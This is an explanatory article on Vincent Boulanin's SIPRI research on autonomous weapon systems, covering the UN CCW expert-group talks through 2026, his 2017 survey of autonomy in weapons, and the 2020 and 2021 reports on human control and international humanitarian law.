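# Vincent Boulanin's work at SIPRI on autonomous weapons and military AI

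## What is Vincent Boulanin's role in the debate on autonomous weapons?

Vincent Boulanin is a political scientist who studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence and what rules governments should set for it. He directs the Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and has written extensively on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have argued about these weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. As a researcher, Boulanin explains the technology and the law to the diplomats who negotiate.

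### Career and funding

Boulanin received a doctorate from the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in Paris in October 2014, with a dissertation on the European arms industry's expansion into the security business, according to Science Media Hub's short biography, *Vincent Boulanin*. He joined SIPRI the same year, early in the UN debate on autonomous weapons. In an interview, Science Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2019), he said he took up the subject because he had noticed "many myths and misconceptions" about AI and robotics in those early discussions.

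The earliest papers SIPRI lists for Boulanin include one from November 2015 on Article 36 reviews, the legal checks of new weapons that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires. In 2016 he published a stocktaking of the UN debate, a primer on autonomy and a study of where the innovation was coming from. He then led the November 2017 survey of autonomy in existing weapons, with Maaike Verbruggen as co-author.

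SIPRI is an independent institute that studies armaments, arms control and conflict, but governments pay for some of its work. Foreign ministries, including Switzerland's, funded the 2017 survey, which SIPRI offered to diplomats and civil society groups as a guide to the technology. The European Union funds a project on the misuse of civilian AI that Boulanin co-leads, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was SIPRI's partner in a 2020 report on human control. Some of these backers have a position in the debate. Switzerland was one of 42 states that asked in September 2025 to move towards negotiations, and the ICRC wants a treaty. These positions are relevant when reading the reports, but they are not evidence that anyone distorted a finding.

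### A decade of talks in Geneva

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires warring parties to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. It applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. States disagree about whether autonomous weapons also need their own rules. They debate this mainly in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

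The parties agreed in 2013 to take up autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016. At their 2016 review conference they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports, and the group has led the work since 2017.

In 2019 the GGE adopted 11 guiding principles. In the SIPRI Yearbook chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) single out two points of consensus: IHL applies to these weapons, and humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use them because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Neither point rules out any particular weapon. In 2023 the parties told the GGE to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, but left open whether the instrument would be legally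 binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, gathered the proposals in a "rolling text" that he kept revising.

The group spent much of 2025 debating individual words. The term in UN documents is *lethal* autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), and China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep "lethal" because it is in the group's mandate. Most states wanted to remove it. They argued that whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and that a text about lethal systems might leave a loophole for those that injure people or damage objects.

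States had a similar dispute over the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted the text to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, because they feared that a broader description would include guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues think these disputes are less technical than they look, because states have an interest in how many kinds of weapon a future instrument would cover.

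The argument about human control is harder to settle through drafting. In 2025 most states accepted the chair's phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and most agreed that the amount of control a lawful attack needs depends on the circumstances. They disagreed about whether the law already requires such control. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that IHL does, at least implicitly. The United States regards human control and judgment as useful for complying with the law but not required by it. A treaty clause on human control would therefore restate an existing duty if Austria is right, but create a new one if the United States is.

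### The two camps

*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring group linked to the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts 130 states that support a legally binding instrument. It also counts 76 that are ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, though some of the 76 have not yet endorsed a binding instrument. Supporters increasingly agree on a two-tier approach that would ban AWS that nobody could use in compliance with IHL and limit all others, but they have not settled which weapons belong in each tier. In a working paper for the last GGE session, the ICRC (2026) wanted the ban to include weapons that target people.

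States in the other camp think existing law is enough and want the GGE to keep clarifying how IHL applies, without a mandate to negotiate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, lists Russia, the United States and Israel among the opponents of a timetable for binding rules. According to the summary, the United States largely prefers to let each state set its own controls in line with IHL. The two camps do not follow military alliances. France and Germany joined the call for a negotiating mandate, but the United Kingdom did not.

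### What the 2026 meetings produced

The GGE met in March and again from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and on the last day it adopted a final report by consensus. The report contains the set of elements the mandate had asked for, including a new description of the weapons, which Aurel Sari examined in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The description covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can, without an operator intervening, identify, select and engage a target and kill someone by doing so. At least in that sentence, both disputes of 2025 ended with the narrower wording, which includes all three functions and lethality.

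The description is very wide in another respect. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which Sari takes to mean that the weapon could not work without them. On that reading, a military weather station would not have counted, because a missile battery can fire without its data. The new wording drops that requirement. Sari points out that a sensor or an analysis program in a military network might now count as part of an AWS merely because it *could* contribute to targeting, and a state might then have to put it through an Article 36 review. The chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this and expects the question to come up again in any negotiation.

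Supporters of a treaty disagreed about the report's value. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text understated the progress made, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Magnus Løvold called it heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November had to decide what to do next. Expectations were high, partly because the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had called in 2023 for a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Delegates were still repeating that call at an October 2025 event, according to the UN disarmament office's account, *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations, but the conference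 did not agree to do so. It ran past its Friday deadline into the morning of 21 November and ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

According to Løvold, the draft started the week as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. By Friday afternoon it had become a "framework protocol", which few delegates could explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on the last night, the text still contained the verb "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the details of these closed-door sessions rest on his account.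 The Associated Press agrees with him on the result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty.

Earlier in the year, Bruun and colleagues had described two ways around such a deadlock. One is the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus to make decisions and where 96 states had joined informal consultations on AWS in May 2025. The other is a treaty made outside the UN, like the conventions on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Most states still preferred the CCW in 2025, and Bruun and colleagues expected the appeal of the alternatives to depend on whether the GGE could agree on a way forward. Løvold now thinks that states serious about rules will have to look elsewhere. A treaty made elsewhere could avoid the veto, but it would not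 bind Russia or the United States unless they chose to join.

### Boulanin's briefings

SIPRI's profile page, *Dr Vincent Boulanin*, lists a paper on the development of autonomy in the military sphere that he presented to a CCW informal meeting of experts in Geneva. The German foreign ministry published the paper in a 2016 collection. The page also lists several presentations to the GGE in Geneva, without dates or subjects.

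Boulanin's better-documented appearances are at side events, which institutes and governments hold around the official sessions but outside the group's proceedings. On 10 April 2018, during a GGE session, Boulanin moderated a SIPRI discussion of Article 36 reviews. Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018) summarizes the discussion. Netta Goussac, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, said that few states had ever developed a national procedure for such reviews. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 wanted reviewers to check that a weapon allowed for human control, but conceded that this requires accurate information about time, place and objective, which is not always available. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency warned that an autonomous system becomes unpredictable outside the conditions for which engineers designed it. Hagström thought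 perfect predictability was impossible, so much depended on testing and trained operators.

On 29 June 2021, SIPRI held an online briefing for GGE delegates to launch a report on AWS and IHL. Boulanin spoke alongside Dustin Lewis of Harvard Law School and Maya Brehm of the ICRC, after opening remarks by the Swiss ambassador Felix Baumann. On 3 March 2026, during the GGE's spring session, Boulanin and Goussac, by then a SIPRI colleague, presented their report on military AI procurement at an event SIPRI organised with Canada's defence department. Other SIPRI researchers sometimes appear in Geneva instead of Boulanin. SIPRI reported that Laura Bruun, Alexander Blanchard and Goussac followed the debate and presented findings at the September 2025 session.

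Boulanin briefed members of the UN Security Council at a virtual "Arria-formula" meeting on 17 May 2021. SIPRI's profile says he briefed the Council, which makes the occasion sound grander than it was. Council members convene Arria-formula meetings informally to hear outside speakers, and the meetings are not Council sessions and cannot take decisions in its name. China organised this one with Kenya and Mexico, in cooperation with Egypt, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2021). The subject was much broader than weapons: in their concept note, the organisers covered AI, digital technology, biotechnology and new materials, and asked, among other things, how peacekeepers might use them. According to SIPRI's summary, Boulanin spoke about trends in these technologies, their risks and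 benefits for international security, and how states might govern them. The other two briefers, Nakamitsu and Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, were senior UN officials.

In 2024 Boulanin became a high-level expert to the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The commission shares its name and subject with the REAIM summits, which began in The Hague in 2023. The summits deal with military AI in general, from decision support to logistics, while the GGE deals only with weapons.

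Boulanin writes and speaks about military AI for a wider public. He discussed the law on autonomous weapons with the Swedish podcast Fredspodden (2020) and wrote on regulating military AI for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2021. The *Vincent Boulanin* page on the ICRC's law blog lists an article he wrote with Marta Bo about accountability for violations of IHL. He also co-hosts a podcast that SIPRI produces with the UN disarmament office, whose guests have included people from Google DeepMind and the robot maker Boston Dynamics. SIPRI's profile of him mentions no testimony to a parliament, but SIPRI (2026) launched its 2026 Yearbook, which includes a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, at the Swedish Parliament on 9 June during an open meeting of the Committee on Foreign Affairs.

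## What did Boulanin's survey of autonomy in weapons find?

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) counted 49 systems that could attack a target without an operator's approval. Armed forces had already owned such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and the survey found only one type that could use this ability offensively. Part of this account is now out of date because of the war in Ukraine.

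### How the authors made the survey

The project began in February 2016, when states in Geneva still defined "autonomy" differently. Some definitions were so broad that they covered weapons already in service, and others so narrow that no existing weapon qualified. Boulanin planned four working papers as a "reality check" for the delegates, and two came out that December. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016) explained how the technology works. *Mapping the innovation ecosystem driving the advance of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016) traced where the research was done and took no side on a new treaty. The full report followed in November 2017, as the GGE met for the first time.

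For this one-year study, Boulanin and Verbruggen reviewed the civilian and military literature, interviewed experts and mapped military research projects in the ten largest arms-producing countries and China. They also built a dataset, which by April 2017 covered 381 systems from 12 countries: the United States, Russia, China, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and five in Western Europe. Of these, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and the status of 11 was unclear. They included unarmed systems partly because someone could arm them later.

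The dataset was not comprehensive. It relied on open sources such as company websites, press releases, newspapers and YouTube videos. The authors looked for three independent sources on each system but often failed to find them, and they colour-coded each entry for reliability. Their counts can therefore show that a kind of weapon exists, but not what share of the world's arsenals it makes up.

### Judging the task instead of the weapon

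Boulanin and Verbruggen thought that neither of two common scales for grading a machine's autonomy worked well for a whole weapon. The first is based on human involvement, meaning whether someone must approve an action, can only step in to stop it, or has no role at all. That involvement can differ between two functions of the same weapon or change during a mission. The second scale, which engineers often use, is based on the machine's sophistication and runs from automatic devices that follow fixed steps to autonomous ones that choose between courses of action. Experts disagree about where "automatic" ends and "autonomous" begins.

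They preferred a functional approach, which Boulanin had set out in 2016. It starts from the task the machine performs alone. Autonomous navigation may raise no serious legal or ethical problems, while autonomous targeting may raise several. Human involvement and the machine's sophistication still matter, but the analyst judges them separately for each function.

In every autonomous function, the machine senses its surroundings, its control system decides on a response, and its physical parts act. The survey's simplest example of a decision rule is that of a landmine, which detonates if the weight on it is between X and Y kilograms. A rule like this works only where the sensor can register everything that matters, and weight does not distinguish a soldier from a farmer. The Meteor air-to-air missile is much more advanced, because its software compares possible routes to its target and finds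 the quickest and most energy-efficient one. But a person chooses the Meteor's target, which is not true of the mine, so ranking the two by sophistication would mislead anyone worried about targeting.

### What the weapons could do in 2017

Autonomy was most common in movement, its least controversial use. In the dataset, 277 systems could steer themselves in some way, though most of those with autonomous navigation only followed coordinates that an operator had entered. At least 154 used autonomy for some part of targeting, and at least 56 to collect or process intelligence. Autonomy was rarer in the two remaining areas, cooperation with other machines and "health management", such as refuelling or detecting faults.

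The 154 targeting systems included 24 that were unarmed or of unclear status and only found targets for others. In another 50, software helped to find the target but a person decided whether to fire. Open sources did not settle the matter for 31 more. That left 49 that could attack without an operator's direct involvement, and the appendix lists the same number:

| Type of weapon | Models listed | What they attack |
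|---|---|---|
| Air defence systems | 19 | Incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft |
| Active protection systems | 17 | Missiles and rockets fired at an armoured vehicle |
| Loitering weapons | 9 (4 operational, 5 cancelled) | Mainly radars, when working alone |
| Robotic sentry guns | 3 | People |
| Combat drones | 1 (Taranis, in development) | Not specified |

The total is a little high. It includes the five cancelled weapons and two sentry guns, South Korea's SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech, which the survey elsewhere describes as only alerting an operator, who then takes control.

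Most of the 49 systems were defensive because humans react too slowly to stop incoming fire. An active protection system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away. A system that reacts in half a millisecond can stop one fired from within 10 metres. The targets are also comparatively easy to recognise. The American Phalanx gun, which protects ships, checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship and whether its speed falls within a set range.

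Crews supervise air defence systems and can stop an attack, but the survey warned against relying too much on this supervision. In 1988 the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly registered an Iranian airliner as climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew mistook it for an attacking warplane and shot it down.

Target recognition was much weaker on land. The software had worked on the same principle since the 1970s, comparing sensor data with a stored target profile. It could recognise a tank by its shape and height or a submarine by its sound, but it made more mistakes in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Sentry guns could detect a person but could not tell a civilian from a soldier. Machine learning was a promising way to improve recognition, but in 2017 its use in weapons was still experimental. Developers had too little training data and could not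 reliably predict how a trained system would react to unfamiliar input.

Loitering weapons, also called suicide drones, were the exception among offensive weapons. They circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. Most were remote-controlled, but four Israeli models could find and attack targets on their own: the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K. They apparently did so only against air-defence radars, which can be located by the signals they emit.

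The Harpy, the oldest of the four, shows how the functions fit together:

- Before launch, people set the area, the type of target and how long the weapon may search.
- For navigation, it follows GPS coordinates or a programmed route to that area.
- For detection and identification, its seeker searches for radar signals that fit the target profile.
- If there are several targets, programmed rules can determine which comes first.
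- To attack, it dives into the radar and explodes.

No operator takes part after the Harpy is launched. The Harop and the Harpy NG also have a mode in which an operator watches and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop this way in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, hitting targets that included a bus full of volunteers. The label "fully autonomous" fits the Harpy after launch but omits choices that matter a great deal for the law. For example, the Harpy can search for two hours and the Harpy NG for nine, which leaves more time for conditions on the ground to change.

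Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had cancelled comparable weapons because of cost, technical problems and controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times. Prospective buyers of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun designed to fire on its own, asked for safeguards. According to its manufacturer, every user had set the gun to require a person's approval before firing.

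### Why armed forces wanted more, and what held them back

Autonomy offers speed, endurance and the ability to work where an enemy jams communications. It also lets many machines operate together and might reduce staffing. A US Air Force study estimated that having one pilot control several drones could cut personnel by half or more. Among the countries surveyed, only the United States had officially made autonomy central to its future strategy, though Russia and China were paying close attention.

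The survey found several kinds of obstacles to autonomy in weapons. Engineers lacked good ways to test systems that learn, and soldiers often distrusted machines or saw them as a threat to their profession. The law restricted autonomous targeting, campaigners opposed it, and budgets were limited.

Civilian companies led the research underlying autonomy in weapons. Five of the largest US defence contractors together spent about $4 billion a year on research and development, less than half of what Microsoft or Toyota spent alone. Arms makers were still needed because military systems, unlike self-driving cars, have to cope with an enemy who is trying to deceive them. Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded that any future controls should apply late in development, when a technology becomes a weapon, because controls on basic research would be impractical and could harm civilian innovation.

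### The advice to the GGE

The authors ended with eight recommendations:

1. Discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of autonomous weapons as a category.
2. Set "full" autonomy aside and examine how autonomy changes human control.
3. Look beyond targeting to swarms and intelligence processing.
4. Clarify what machine learning can and cannot do.
5. Use case studies of real weapons, such as loitering weapons.
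6. Learn from civilian industries such as aviation and carmaking.
7. Make sure that controls do not hold back civilian innovation.
8. Look for ways to stop armed groups from turning civilian technology into weapons.

The first recommendation would have spared delegates a dispute over when a weapon becomes autonomous, but a treaty that regulated functions would still have to specify what it covered. The authors ran into this problem with guided munitions. They left these weapons out of the dataset mainly because covering them would have required a separate study, but they also thought it debatable whether the weapons counted, since people assign the targets in advance. Yet they noted that one of them, the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile, is given only a search area and a type of target, and works much like a loitering weapon. The GGE's 2026 description lists functions, and states had spent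 much of the previous year arguing over which ones to include.

Boulanin and Verbruggen also argued against discussing "full" autonomy, reasoning that no weapon will ever be fully autonomous because people will always write its program and limit its freedom of action at some level. That is true, but the argument has a similar weakness, since it also applies to a landmine and so does not help a negotiator decide how much control is enough. SIPRI did intend the survey as a starting point for further work on that question.

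Campaigners for new rules also found the survey useful. Stop Killer Robots has an entry for it on its website, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*. UNA-UK (2018), the United Nations Association in Britain, cited it as identifying "at least 381 autonomous systems developed for defence purposes". This is looser than the survey's own description, in which the 381 are systems with at least one autonomous function. That function may be only automatic landing, and over half the systems were unarmed.

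### What has changed since 2017

The survey's finding on loitering weapons is now its most outdated. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence published details of the V2U, a Russian loitering weapon that it said could use AI to navigate and strike. The V2U's first known use in combat was in the Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The Washington think tank CSIS, in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, judges that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous system in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian analysts found computers powerful enough to run AI software in intercepted V2Us, but no equipment that would let an operator control them.

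Ukraine has also reported a more recent case, in which a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall on 6 July 2026 and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage of this and other drones say they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times. Ukraine is a party to the war, and much of the public evidence comes from its own analysts. A missing radio link is strong evidence that nobody steered a drone after launch but weaker evidence of how it selected its target, so analysts also examine its software, computing power and behaviour in flight.

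Machine learning is now used in the field as well. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) dates Russia's first use of machine vision in loitering weapons to the second half of 2023, with the Lancet-3. Jamming was the main reason, because a drone that can home in on its target by itself can finish an attack after losing contact with its operator. On the Ukrainian side, Vasyl Martyshchenko, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes a description of AI that spots a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it.

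Most of these drones still depend on people. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War wrote that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets independently. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* says both armies still need skilled operators. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* that AI could not fully replace the operator. These accounts are compatible with the evidence on the V2U if only a small share of drone attacks are fully autonomous. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove people from targeting completely.

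Boulanin and Verbruggen were better at identifying the pressures towards autonomy than at judging how soon they would take effect. They expected small, affordable weapons to lead the adoption of autonomy, and they listed the ability to operate in jammed areas among its main attractions. But they thought armed forces were unlikely to deploy machine learning in weapons in the near future, and Russia did so about six years later.

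## How much human control does Boulanin say autonomous weapons need?

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue that the people who use an autonomous weapon system must be reasonably certain of its effects and must themselves exercise judgement over the use of force in each attack. They set no fixed amount of control, because the control needed to meet these conditions depends on the weapon, the place and the people. But they expect someone will have to supervise the weapon in all but the most static and predictable settings.

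SIPRI and the ICRC published the report jointly. Boulanin wrote it with Neil Davison, a senior adviser at the ICRC; Netta Goussac, who moved from the ICRC to SIPRI that year; and Moa Peldán Carlsson, a SIPRI research assistant. They drew on a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where experts worked through fictional but realistic attacks on land, at sea and in the air. The participants included Richard Moyes and Martin Hagström, who had spoken at Boulanin's side event in Geneva the year before.

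### What the user does not know

The operator of a remote-controlled drone chooses a target and then fires, whereas the user of an AWS activates a weapon that fires later, when its sensors register something that matches its target profile. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. Boulanin told the trade magazine Line of Defence (2021) that this was the main concern: such weapons are "triggered by the environment".

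Boulanin and colleagues see three difficulties for international humanitarian law (IHL) in the use of autonomous weapons, which they call the challenges of numbers, context and predictability. The numbers challenge arises because machines work with measurements, while the law requires judgements that nobody can reduce to measurements. For example, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but neither has a unit of measurement, and there is no set way to convert one into the other.

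The context challenge is that a target's legal status can change over time. A house that enemy troops are using can be a lawful target, but it may stop being one when they leave. Anyone who programs an AWS to attack it relies on assumptions that may be out of date before the weapon fires. Predictability is a problem even with software that follows fixed rules, because the same action has different consequences in an empty street and a crowded one. Machine learning makes the problem worse, especially if the weapon continues to adapt after launch.

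The authors also had to decide when an attack begins, since the main duties under IHL apply to attacks. They chose the moment of activation, because from then on the weapon endangers anyone in its area who fits the target profile, even if it has not yet detected them. On this reading, someone who launches a Harpy NG is responsible for all nine hours of its search. States have not agreed on this. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, cite a 2019 US paper that argued that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack.

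### A test in two parts

The 2020 report turns these concerns into a test for every attack:

1. The user must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the place where it will operate. This requires an understanding of both the weapon and the surroundings.
2. The user must exercise judgement and intent in the use of force, so that a person remains responsible for it.

A weapon can pass one part and fail the other. A well-tested weapon used in an empty desert might have predictable effects even if its user gave the attack no thought, and a conscientious officer might think hard about using a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict.

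The second part is more controversial. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a commander could arguably meet that standard by deciding carefully to launch a weapon and then leaving it alone. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues treated such phrases as different ways of expressing the same concern, which seems to overlook a disagreement between states. A year later, they explained that some states think IHL is mainly about avoiding unlawful effects, citing papers by Israel, Russia and the United States as examples. If only the effects matter, and a machine can reliably produce lawful ones, the law gives no separate reason to require human judgement in each attack, and the second part of the test would be an ethical preference or a new rule.

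Some experts at the workshop thought technology might one day overcome the three challenges, while others thought the law would always require human judgement. Both groups accepted that, at a minimum, users should control the weapon's parameters, the environment and the interaction between people and the machine, so their disagreement has less effect on what armed forces should do now.

### The three kinds of control

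Control over parameters means limiting what the weapon can do. Users or designers can restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the force of the explosion, and they can add a fail-safe that shuts the weapon down if it leaves its area or malfunctions. A narrow target profile helps, but it can only describe physical signs, and whether something is a lawful target often depends on how people are using it. For example, a bridge's appearance doesn't show whether an army needs it.

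Control over the environment means keeping civilians away from the weapon. Navies can declare exclusion zones, and troops on land can put up barriers and warning signs. But Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that fences and signs around minefields did not protect civilians well enough, and states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

The remaining kind of control is human supervision, in which someone watches the weapon and can intervene or switch it off. Borrowing from work by Daniele Amoroso and others, the authors distinguish four ways of dividing the choice of target:

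- The user thinks about the target before every use of force.
- The machine offers a list of targets and the user picks from it.
- The machine picks a target and the user approves the attack.
- The machine picks a target and attacks unless the user stops it.

Only the last of these is openly an AWS, but the middle two may be "AWS masquerading as remote-controlled systems" if the user approves whatever the machine proposes. Approval means little if the operator has a few seconds to decide and sees the target only as a symbol on a radar screen. The authors want the user's deliberation to be "adequate and meaningful", but they do not specify how much time or information this requires.

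People are also bad at supervising machines. They trust a reliable system too much and stop checking it, or they distrust one that has given false alarms and override it when it is right. When something goes wrong after hours of inactivity, they may not understand the situation quickly enough to act. This last problem led to two friendly-fire incidents involving American Patriot air defence systems in Iraq in 2003. John Hawley of the US Army Research Laboratory recalled the commander describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

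Boulanin and colleagues recommend continuous training, better displays and several supervisors with separate tasks. They cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

Two drones with one payload each would therefore need five people. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 survey, which listed a single pilot's ability to control several drones among the attractions of autonomy. The 2020 report goes further, suggesting that it might be better to leave targeting under direct human control wherever people can react fast enough. For many weapons, that amounts to advice against autonomy in the critical functions.

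Jamming is a harder problem because an enemy who cuts the radio link also ends human supervision. Boulanin and his co-authors advise users to plan for this and to rely more on the other controls, such as a narrower range of targets and a fail-safe. But resistance to jamming is one of the main attractions of autonomy, and a fail-safe that stopped the attack at every loss of contact would remove that advantage. If Russia's V2U does operate without a radio link, its users can control it only through its programming and their choice of where to send it.

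Some states also object that a legal duty to supervise would outlaw "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. The 2020 report partly answers this objection by arguing that supervision compensates for what the user of an AWS does not know, and that someone who fires an ordinary guided missile has already chosen the target. This answer is weaker for a missile like the Dual-Mode Brimstone, whose user may specify only an area and a type of target.

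### A ship at sea and a street in a town

The right mix of controls depends on the weapon, the place where it is used and the people using it. The relevant features of the weapon include the type of target, the sensors, the complexity of the software and how long it operates alone. The place matters because users may or may not be able to predict, observe and control what happens there, and an enemy may interfere. The users' abilities also matter, including how well they understand the system and how they share the work. Where one kind of control is weak, the others have to be stronger.

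A ship defending itself against incoming missiles is close to the easiest case. A missile is a military object by nature and will remain one until it arrives. Its speed and path make a narrow target profile possible, and the ship can warn civilian aircraft and vessels to stay away. Supervision is the weak control, because nobody can examine many missiles one by one in the time available. Boulanin and colleagues would compensate with tighter limits on the weapon and its surroundings. They accept that in some narrow circumstances a weapon aimed at objects might not need live supervision. The main remaining danger is that the ship shoots down a civilian aircraft, as the USS Vincennes did.

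Now suppose the weapon searches for enemy fighters in a town. A fighter who surrenders or is badly wounded becomes protected at once, while a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection for as long as they take part. No sensor reading reliably indicates these changes. Users cannot empty the streets or see into every building, and their original assessment becomes less reliable with each extra hour of searching. A programmer might set the weapon to hold fire when it detects a white flag, but people surrender in other ways, and a soldier can also show mercy when the law does not require it.

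In this case, limits on the weapon and its surroundings are unlikely to be enough. The authors think weapons that target people will probably need live supervision in all circumstances, or direct human control, in which case they would no longer be AWS. If jamming made both impossible, the authors' criteria would seem to rule out the attack.

Campaigners want a simpler rule that prohibits all AWS that target people. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot feel compassion and that letting one decide to target people offends the public conscience. The group relies on the Martens Clause, a provision in the Geneva Conventions' Additional Protocol I and earlier treaties that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule applies. Critics reply that opinion surveys are not unanimous and that nobody has settled whose conscience counts. Russia has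 argued that machines may protect civilians better because they do not make the mistakes that human operators make under stress.

The 2020 report leans toward the campaigners' view. It calls the targeting of people ethically "particularly problematic" and gives excluding human targets as an example of a possible limit, but leaves the choice of policy to states. The ICRC has since asked for a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people. A case-by-case test has the advantage of covering weapons aimed at objects with people inside, such as vehicles. But the armed force that wants to use the weapon also judges whether it has enough control, often with information that outsiders cannot see. A ban on a type of target would leave less to that force's judgment. States were still divided in June 2022 about how much weight to give ethics, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Informal discussions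 of the GGE on autonomous weapons consider human control* (2022).

### What the law already requires

In 2021 Boulanin and colleagues asked how much of this human control IHL already requires. They concluded that lawful use depends on people being able to foresee the weapon's effects, administer its operation to limit those effects, and trace what happened back to whoever was responsible. A weapon whose effects nobody can sufficiently foresee would most likely already be unlawful, without a new treaty.

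IHL already prohibits any weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, and states generally accept that the use of force must reflect some human intent. Beyond this and the GGE's guiding principles, they disagree about several basic matters:

- **Judgement:** Some think software may assess whether an attack is lawful if it can do so accurately. Others say only people may.
- **Responsibility:** It could rest with one commander or with everyone in the chain of command.
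- **Evidence:** Some states would let a weapon treat anyone in an area of heavy fighting as a target, or use height, age or gait to help identify a combatant. Others doubt that this is lawful.
- **Supervision:** Some read the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians as requiring supervision throughout the attack. Others say the duty covers only what is feasible at the time.

The 2021 report is more cautious than the 2020 report, which states that weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires "uniquely human judgement". The 2021 report presents this as one of two positions in a debate and concludes that IHL gives no general answer about how people and machines should share the work. Unlike the 2020 report, it was meant to map disagreements among states, so the change does not prove that Boulanin had changed his mind. SIPRI's *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*,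 a later study that drew on a November 2022 workshop, describes the application of some rules to AWS as still unclear or disputed.

### Who is responsible when an attack goes wrong

Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) addressed the ability to trace an attack in a separate report, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which examined state and individual responsibility. A state can be responsible for any violation of IHL by its armed forces or other agents, but an individual can face prosecution only for serious violations that count as war crimes, and prosecutors must then prove a guilty state of mind.

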